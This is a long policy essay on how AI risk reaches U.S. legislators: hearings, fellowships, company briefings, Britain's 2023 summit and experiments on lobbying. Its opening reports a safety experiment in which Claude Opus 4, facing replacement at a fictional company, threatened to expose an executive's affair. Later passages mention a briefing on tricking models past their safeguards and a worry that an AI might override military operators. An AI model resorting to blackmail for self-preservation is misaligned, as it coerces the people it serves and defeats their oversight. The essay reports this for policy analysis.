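Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment that Clark had just described. Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to expose the affair. Dunn attributed the behaviour to "ChatGPT 4, Claude", confusing the products of two rival companies, but he understood that the system had taken a harmful step nobody had asked for. He worried that his own computer might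 use his banking data against him. When Clark said he shouldn't worry because companies study such behaviour and publish the results, Dunn was reasonably unconvinced, since publishing a problem doesn't fix it. He said he was "not sure I feel a lot better".

The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a film clip of what he called "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Moments later he warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". These are different dangers, because an AI that helps Beijing spy on people is still doing what its owner intends. He also announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure this.

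Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI closely, also thought Krishnamoorthi might have misunderstood how DeepSeek's models work. Krishnamoorthi wanted to keep them out of the federal government and cited DeepSeek's policy of storing users' data in China. That policy applies to people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone can download the models and run them on American computers without sending data to China. A reader replied that congressional staff had asked good questions about hidden behaviour that might survive in downloaded models, and that a member with five minutes can't show everything he knows. Mistakes at a hearing are weak evidence of ignorance, and a well-phrased question may reflect the staff's knowledge more than the member's.

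The most important misunderstanding was about the word "race". In his written testimony, Beall (2025) told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage, and the second was the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. At the hearing he described the second race as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it.

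Some members focused only on the race between countries to build superintelligence. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the century, and called for a programme with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony must have "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Transformer quoted this as a sign of growing awareness, but left out his next few sentences, in which he said that losing the race could set off a global crisis and concluded, "We have got to win." He then asked about the location of data centres and whether safety work would slow the country down.

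Beall had partly invited this response by talking about American dominance and saying that superintelligence would be especially dangerous in China's hands. Torres's remarks are also a useful check on zroe1's list, which omits him even though he spoke about superintelligence at length in a public hearing, but includes Burlison for calling AI consequential.

One question seems to have come from OpenAI. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, warned that the Beijing firm Zhipu wanted to "lock in Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West". The same week, Transformer noted a piece from OpenAI's global affairs team saying that Zhipu was helping China "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" ahead of American and European rivals. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, though Nunn's office may have got it second-hand. Mowshowitz doubted the claim, writing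 that no one had been able to explain to him how such a lock-in would work. One of his readers agreed, and pointed out that people can switch to a newer AI model in minutes.

Other members had also learned about AI risk from the industry. Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter, and Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark. But Tokuda based her question on Beall's testimony, so an outside advocate probably helped get loss of control into the record. The subject might have come up without Beall, since Krishnamoorthi had his film clip and his bill ready before any witness spoke.

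When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about requiring outside checks on high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early and that the government and companies should first agree on the tests. Mowshowitz thought Clark should have said yes. A legislator who relies on a company's expert may get an accurate account of the risk but a cautious view of what to do about it.

### The House roundtable, April 2026

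Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held an informal discussion. In *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison said it would cover economic growth and national defence. The seven guests included an executive from the tractor maker John Deere, a lobbyist for manufacturers and Beall, but nobody from a company that builds frontier models. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), Burlison, a former software engineer, said in his prepared remarks that red tape does "not make AI safer" and only slows American companies down.

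The members had other worries. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images using a real person's likeness. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing such images without consent, so he had either forgotten the law or was asking about making the images rather than publishing them.

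John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop the U.S. military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. He was imagining a machine that overrides its operators because of values somebody gave it, which is a problem of control, though few people would classify it as AI safety. People who worry about loss of control fear the same thing, but they usually expect the machine to do something terrible rather than to refuse.

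Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. His written points, in *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (Atkinson, 2026), began with economic growth. He argued that if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than forecast, the American economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045.

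Crane's question matters because he is a Republican and asked it at an event about growth and competition. But he was asking about belief, and unlike Moran he didn't describe how the destruction might happen. Anthropic had recently announced that its Mythos model was so good at hacking that the company would limit who could use it. This alarmed many members and may have prompted some of the talk of danger. In the Associated Press report, no one seems to have asked a version of Crane's question that could lead to a bill, such as which tests a developer should have to pass. A short news report leaves out most of a long discussion, however, so someone may have asked a better question that wasn't reported.

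Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat on the economic subcommittee, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place before "the house is on fire". His prediction matches that of the anonymous congressional staff who, in the same month, mostly expected no federal AI framework to pass.

### How AI became a party issue

Members of both parties recall a time when they cooperated more. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of twelve Democrats and twelve Republicans, which agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of the cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed President Trump's hands-off approach. Some cooperation remains. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws.

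In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for the causes of polarization in state legislatures, which had begun to regulate AI before Congress did. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans were 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the survey's percentages are rough. The researchers also used votes, testimony and debates to study four cases of states passing AI laws between 2019 and 2022.

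The survey found broad agreement on general questions. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65 percent of all the legislators preferred to start regulating immediately. The parties were more divided when a question involved an older dispute. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. On self-driving cars, where neither party had an established position, the figures were 28 and 31 percent.

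Jacobson and colleagues use the survey and the cases to identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into.

A 2019 Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem matters. It concerned software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first said the software might be racially biased, and opponents denied that such bias existed. The Republican sponsor then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed its inputs. He dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept one to open it to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

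In Illinois, support from both parties depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law that passed with such support required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews to report the applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Some Republicans voted against it as a burden on small businesses, even though it had no enforcement provisions. The survey found a similar split, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferring formal regulation to softer oversight. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild rules was partly an illusion, because Democrats may have accepted them as a first step while Republicans may have hoped they would prevent stronger ones.

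In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a Colorado bill setting rules on AI in insurance pricing, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of another Colorado bill, which limited facial recognition in schools and police departments. Only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. That bill won some Republican votes, including from vocal critics of the insurance bill.

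An industry that AI threatens can bring Republican votes to a bill that civil rights groups could not pass alone. A trade group for bail insurance companies, for example, helped draft the Idaho bill, because software that gets more people released without bail would cost its members money.

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing an issue in a friendlier policy area. Each established area, such as policing or education, has its own interest groups and party positions, and a new issue tends to inherit them. AI touches so many areas that its advocates can often choose among them. The Colorado bill combined policing with schools, which made it look less like another fight over crime. Supporters of the Idaho bill presented it as being about how government uses technology, and a witness helped by describing a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in its health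 programme for poor people.

The four cases behind this explanation were all successful bills, so they can't show how often party conflict kills a bill. They also differ in many ways besides the ones the researchers stress, and none was about frontier AI. Still, the four causes fit what happened in Congress fairly well. Many Democrats came to see AI as a question of jobs and corporate power, and many Republicans came to see it as a contest with China. The proposals moved from recommendations to binding rules, and technology companies grew close to a Republican administration. The general political divide over regulation would probably have reached AI anyway, but these changes may have brought it sooner.

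Loss of control had not become one party's issue by early 2026, judging by zroe1's list and by Republicans such as Moran and Crane. Advocates could try to keep it that way by presenting it as a matter of national security, where Republicans are more willing to see government act. But the June 2025 hearing suggests that this framing may distort the warning. A committee on China took Beall's concerns about superintelligence seriously, but some of its members treated them as part of the competition with China. Supporters of the Idaho bill also gave up some substance for support, winning every vote for a bill that no longer required anyone to check for bias.

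## Experts and companies that already advise government

Members of Congress can learn about AI without outside advocates. Some have a computer scientist on staff whose salary a foundation pays. They can also request reports from Congress's own researchers, and AI companies are willing to brief their aides. This advice would continue without advocacy groups, so it is the baseline for judging what outside advocates add. An advocate changes very little by explaining loss of control over AI to an office that already employs someone who can explain it.

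### Experts on loan to Congress

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government as fellows since 1973. The 2025–26 class has 148 fellows, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Six of the 38 belonged to an AI cohort, which AAAS chose from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025).

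Two newer programmes specialise in technology. TechCongress has sent 130 fellows to Congress since 2016, according to its *About Us* page. The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI and biotechnology, and places people in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. In a given year, the three programmes probably have fewer than a hundred people in Congress, among some 12,000 aides. Congressional offices want more fellows. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025), a former fellow recalls that 36 AAAS fellows had about 90 congressional openings to choose from.

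The host office gets this help free because the programmes raise the money elsewhere. TechCongress takes no money from companies and lets no funder supply more than a quarter of its budget. Horizon grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class. Horizon's base salary for a standard fellow has risen from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for the class of 2027, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

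Fellows spend a few weeks or months learning how Congress works and finding an office, then do much the same job as other policy staff. They read bills, meet companies and campaigners, and advise colleagues. TechCongress warns applicants in its *Application & Fellowship Resources* that fellows rarely get a law passed during their fellowship. They can still affect what Congress hears. TechCongress lists among their achievements helping to organise the May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

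The host office decides what a fellow works on. Ellen Marsh could take on a fellow who feared loss of control and assign him to work on software for crop insurers all year. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the work of the 15 fellows of 2026, and nine of the descriptions mention AI. The subjects include jobs, data centres, surveillance and national security, but no description mentions loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the long federal draft on frontier models, has a fellow working on consumer privacy. Each description is only a line or two, so TechCongress may have left out some fellows' work on catastrophic risk.

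Many fellows stay in policy afterwards, but the share is unclear. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. TechCongress says on one page that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, and on another that about a third stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry. Its two statements are consistent only if think tanks and civil society groups count as the public sector.

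### What two Senate advisers worked on

Kiri Wagstaff spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she applied machine learning to space exploration. On 18 August 2023, AAAS offered her a place in its first AI cohort, and she flew to Washington twelve days later. In the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, she analysed bills on AI, NASA and aviation. She also met constituents and companies, and trained colleagues to use AI.

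Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI laws, and Kelly told her which ones he preferred. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have created a national strategy and a public campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. She then had to find a Republican to co-lead the bill. Some offices were busy with other AI topics, one pointed out that Kelly wasn't on the relevant committee, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed to co-lead it, and the two senators introduced it in July 2024, almost a year after Wagstaff arrived.

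The bill did not become law in that Congress. In May 2025 Kelly, Rounds and two other senators introduced a new version, merged with a similar bill. It kept a five-year publicity campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. Hardly anyone objects to teaching the public about AI, so a bill that restricted frontier models would presumably have been much harder to find sponsors for. Wagstaff was limited by needing the senator's approval, then a partner in the other party, then a committee's time. She doesn't describe anyone telling her to avoid a subject.

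Serena Booth, a computer scientist in the same cohort, worked for the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Her talk, summarised in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, begins with laws that already govern AI without mentioning it. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give a reason when they refuse a loan. In her view, this effectively rules out deep learning for such decisions, because nobody can say exactly why such a system reached its answer.

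Banks increasingly rent AI models and computing from technology companies. Booth also found that two of the seven federal financial regulators, including the agency that oversees mortgage finance, lack the power to examine those suppliers. Few campaigners would have noticed this gap. Booth recommends giving the mortgage agency this power, which she calls a simple solution.

This useful expertise closely follows the committee's responsibilities. An adviser on banking can bring up mortgage software at any meeting, but has no natural occasion to bring up the possibility that people will lose control of a frontier model. Wagstaff advises researchers who want to share their expertise to contact their own legislators and write a one-page brief, preferably delivering it in person. She thinks one person from outside can have a large influence, which suggests that fellows had not covered everything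 their offices needed.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

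The critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that Congress was considering regulating. They also feared that its fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules on present harms, which would cost technology companies more.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. Fellows and their hosts choose the work, which has included checking AI tools for fairness and running a federal programme of free COVID tests. He added that some people who leave the big AI companies become their critics.

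His reply deals with instructions from donors, but a donor can influence Congress without giving instructions. When a foundation pays for experts in AI rather than, say, housing, work on AI becomes cheaper for the office, and Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that the office will do more of it. Whoever selects the fellows also affects which AI problems the office hears about, even if nobody asks applicants for their opinions.

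There is little evidence that the fellows got the Senate to focus on extinction risk. Schumer and his three colleagues held nine closed forums in late 2023, one of which covered "doomsday scenarios", and published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Wagstaff's summary of the roadmap lists research funding first, then training, case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, and elections. The roadmap had a section on AI risks, but it proposed no binding limits on frontier models. The fellows are more likely to have influenced Blumenthal's licensing plan, though that idea may have come from Altman, who recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023.

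A later attack, from the right, concerned limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted Horizon fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize preventing human extinction. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow before introducing a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Republicans worried about China had their own reasons to support such a bill, so the fellow may have added technical detail or nothing at all.

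Some people who fear extinction have the opposite complaint. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* is a forum post whose title means that Horizon's people aren't convinced of extinction risk. In the comments, one reader thought that some Horizon fellows were working against efforts to reduce that risk. Another guessed that Horizon deliberately mixes people who worry about extinction with people who want good technology policy in general. Complaints from both sides are hard to reconcile with a disciplined campaign to plant believers in Congress, though they don't prove that Horizon is neutral.

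The funding may now reduce fellows' influence. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A Republican chief of staff might reasonably hesitate to accept a fellow whose funding could draw the same accusation.

### Congress's own researchers

Congress once had a body that could have checked what fellows, companies and campaigners told it. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which wrote about 750 reports over 23 years. Committee leaders requested the studies and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them, according to Transformer. An office could therefore cite an OTA report without having to defend its source. A Republican majority led by Newt Gingrich closed the OTA in the 1990s to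 make government smaller. The OTA then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on some of this work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it "better than nothing". Kosar and Zach Graves both advocate a new OTA, which Graves thinks would cost about $100 million a year. That is little by federal standards, but voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff. Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after the release of ChatGPT.

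A new OTA would help an aide who has heard one account of a risk from Anthropic and another from a campaign group, and now has to decide between them alone. But it might not have put loss of control on the agenda. The old OTA studied what committee leaders asked it to, and a chair who has never heard of a risk won't request a report on it.

Think tanks have started teaching existing government staff about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation trains aides and administration officials through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, and takes more senior people to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers congressional staff a six-week course with a "market-oriented lens". Both programs are open about their point of view, which makes it easier for aides to take it into account.

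### Briefings by AI companies

Companies know things about their models that outsiders can't. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They discussed new models skilled at hacking, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, the latter of which was being released in stages, and what such models meant for power grids and other critical infrastructure. They also discussed a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it had held several such briefings in Congress that week, and one at the White House.

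No campaign group could have replaced these meetings, since few outsiders had used the models. But the companies chose what to show, and aides could not easily tell what had been left out. The two topics, hackers and Chinese copying, also suited the companies, because both are threats from other people and the obvious response is for government to work more closely with the companies. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, praised "productive partnerships between industry and government".

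Another briefing the same week made a stronger impression on members. It showed how people can trick or alter AI models to get round their safeguards, and might then use them to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". Axios doesn't say who gave the demonstration. This one briefing seems to have made at least two Republicans take misuse more seriously, but neither mentioned loss of control afterwards.

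Companies sometimes tell legislators about loss of control. Jack Clark of Anthropic did so at the China committee's hearing in 2025, but he was more cautious about rules that would bind companies.

### Britain in 2023

The British government moved much faster than Congress. In March 2023 it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Ten weeks later Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced the first global summit on AI safety.

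The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had just published an open letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth argued in a Financial Times essay that the race towards "God-like AI" had to slow down. That month the government also announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the official statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Six days later, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released the statement on extinction risk, which the same three company heads had signed. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June and appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce later that month.

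The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models, though nothing obliged them to. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to Transformer, the institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for researchers.

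Most of the warnings came from outside government, as did some of the people who worked on the response. Scientists and two nonprofits got newspapers to cover the risk of extinction. Hogarth and Matt Clifford, both technology investors, were also outsiders. Clifford advised Sunak and helped prepare the summit. Ministers and officials provided the money, sent the invitations and decided to act. In May, Sunak discussed the danger with company heads rather than campaigners.

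Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and a summit was a good way to show it, so he might well have held an AI event without the outside warnings. The warnings more plausibly changed its subject, from AI's benefits or everyday harms to the dangers of frontier models. Even that effect is hard to separate from the companies' influence, because their leaders were giving the same warning in person.

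Other outsiders got much less of what they wanted. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that it focused on speculative risks and shut out the people AI was already affecting. Supporters of a pause in AI development didn't get one either. Sunak said before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he left office without proposing a law on frontier models.

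### The American institute and two new names

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had first given its taskforce. The institute still recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release.

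Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and oppose what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation.

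The changes were larger in Washington. Britain's institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The American centre's published duties included little on this subject, and the word "safety" had become politically awkward. Its staff could still test whether a model helped someone build a weapon, because the Republican administration also wanted that information. In both countries, work on misuse by hostile states and criminals survived a change of government more easily than work that the new government associated with its opponents.

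### What an official post allows

Insiders are well placed to test AI models, particularly for cyber and biological misuse. This work requires access to unreleased models, secret intelligence about attackers, and specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one. An outside group that explains these risks to security officials will probably add little. It may add more by explaining them to legislators, who don't automatically hear what a government institute has found.

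Official posts make public campaigning difficult. British civil servants must be politically impartial and carry out ministers' policy, so they can't run a public campaign against it. A congressional aide speaks for a member and can't attack the member's position in a newspaper. Fellows face the same constraint, and the selection process may screen out the most committed campaigners. TechCongress says it avoids candidates with narrow "policy objectives, or agendas", which protects its reputation with both parties but makes it less likely that a fellow will press one unpopular cause for a year.

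A demand to halt the development of more capable AI is even harder for government advisers to make. Companies initially gave the testing institutes access to their models voluntarily, and a company could withdraw that access if an institute publicly called for the company to stop. Governments also want the investment that AI companies bring. Hogarth had argued in print for slowing the AI race, but as chair of the taskforce he hired researchers and built a body that could test models but had no power to stop them. He may well have achieved more that way than by writing more essays, but people without government posts still had to make the public case for slowing down.

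## Experiments on whether outside contact moves legislators

Some legislators' offices would have learned about AI risk from a fellow or a company even without a briefing from advocates. When advocates choose whom to brief, comparing briefed offices with the rest is misleading, because the two groups may already have differed in their interest in AI. Researchers therefore choose at random. If a coin toss decides whether each of a few hundred legislators gets a briefing, the two groups should be about equally interested in AI beforehand, and any later difference too large to be luck is the effect of the briefing.

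Few experiments have tested whether outside contact influences legislators on AI. Most of the evidence comes from other issues, such as school bullying, veterans' benefits and local tax collection.

### Emails about AI in 2021

The main AI experiment took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the country. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

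One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

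Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones in both parties, according to Schiff and Schiff.

These percentages are relative to the control group, whose rate Schiff and Schiff don't give in their summary of the study. If 20 in every thousand control offices engaged, stories would have brought in about seven more per thousand, compared with 34 more if 100 did. A rate as low as 20 per thousand is quite possible, since only about 2 percent of offices answered the same researchers' emailed survey that December, though a survey takes much more effort than a click.

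Offices in high-capacity legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged much more than offices in states whose legislators meet for only a month or so a year. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the least access to information may be the hardest to reach. But legislative capacity was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the states could explain the pattern. And the finding about states without AI laws may matter less now that legislators almost everywhere have introduced AI bills.

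A click shows only that someone, often an aide, paid attention. It doesn't show that anyone could explain the subject afterwards, believed the email or voted differently. The messages also weren't about loss of control. A story about losing control of a future system might do worse than the stories in the experiment, because readers would have to imagine most of it, whereas Williams's arrest had really happened and was easy to picture.

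Attention may also be harder to increase once an issue is familiar. *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change* (Loria, Pugel and colleagues, 2025) found that email outreach did attract attention, but that common advocacy techniques did not improve engagement with the emails. American legislators have been hearing about climate change for decades, and most have probably seen all the techniques before.

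### Calls and emails from constituents

Messages from voters have had some of the largest effects on how legislators vote. In 2011, a health coalition in Michigan campaigned for a bill requiring every public school to adopt a policy against bullying. Bergan (2015) describes an experiment that he and Rick Cole built into the campaign. A consulting firm phoned people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill, asked if they would tell their legislator to support it, and put those who agreed straight through. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each chosen legislator and none to the others.

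Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests that a few calls are enough because state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so a few votes either way would have changed the result noticeably.

Bergan had earlier tested emails in New Hampshire. In both states, he studied real campaigns with the permission of the coalitions running them, according to MSUToday (2023). *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that an average of three emails per legislator raised support for the New Hampshire bill by 20 points, though one of its footnotes gives the figure as 12. Three emails seem less trivial given that, according to the post, each New Hampshire legislator represents only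 about 3,000 people.

In Congress, 22 more messages would be easy to miss, since House offices were getting more than a thousand mass messages a week by 2020. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that it would take about 17,000 messages to change the outcome of a vote in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million to change one in Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. The estimate for Congress comes mainly from scaling up the Michigan figure for population and then doubling it. The calculation also assumes that each additional message has the same effect, although the Michigan experiment found no gain beyond the first 22 calls. The author admits that two experiments, each on a single bill, are "not much to go on".

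A campaign first has to persuade constituents to call, and frightening them may not help. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a study in which Levine and Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some emails warned that it would threaten the recipients' food supply or their health. The warnings made people more favourable to environmental action, but the food warning reduced petition signatures by 15 percent and the health warning reduced them by 13 percent. Levine and Kline thought that people who felt threatened became less generous with their time and money.

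Magee runs an education advocacy group and has reason to want advocacy to work, which makes this finding easier to trust. If AI is similar, telling voters that it could kill them might lead more of them to agree but fewer to call. A personal approach looks more promising. In another experiment that Magee describes, 11 percent of a healthcare group's members signed a pledge after an email that quoted their own earlier survey answers, compared with 3.7 percent after a standard email.

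### Briefings from lobbyists and from staff

AI safety groups mostly brief legislators directly, and the experiments most similar to this approach found no effect. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four of these experiments between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists who already had good relationships in the legislatures they lobbied.

The first experiment was in a Southern state and involved 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature and had interviewed several of its members on his public access television show. He was due to brief 24 randomly chosen members on four bills each, and met 22 of them in person. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to another group of members. The researchers then counted how often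 members cosponsored the bills.

Members cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills when nobody had briefed them, 13.5 percent after briefings from the veteran and 26.7 percent after briefings from the staff member. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can persuade legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist.

The evidence for this is weaker than the researchers suggest. By chance, the staff member's group got more than its share of two bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staff member's effect shrank from ten points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily have been luck. The veteran's effect was a fall of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so a gain of two or three points is still possible. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect for the veteran but doesn't prove that the staff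 member was more persuasive.

An experiment the year before, with the same person in the same legislature, is some further evidence in the staff member's favour. Briefings raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points from a base of nearly ten percent. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had briefed about 75 legislators himself on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, so the briefings came in effect from colleagues. If they worked because legislators trust their colleagues, an AI safety group might achieve more by informing a committee's staff, or a fellow whom members already rely on, than by meeting the members itself.

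The other three experiments tested much weaker contact, in a Northern state with a full-time legislature. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, and gave each legislator a page of research on one of the items. Legislators tweeted slightly less often about an item if they had received research on it, but the numbers were tiny, with three tweets against six in the first year and five against seven in the second. Every legislator was asked to tweet, so these two experiments measured the effect of the research, not of hearing from a lobbyist. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100, and nobody in either group tweeted.

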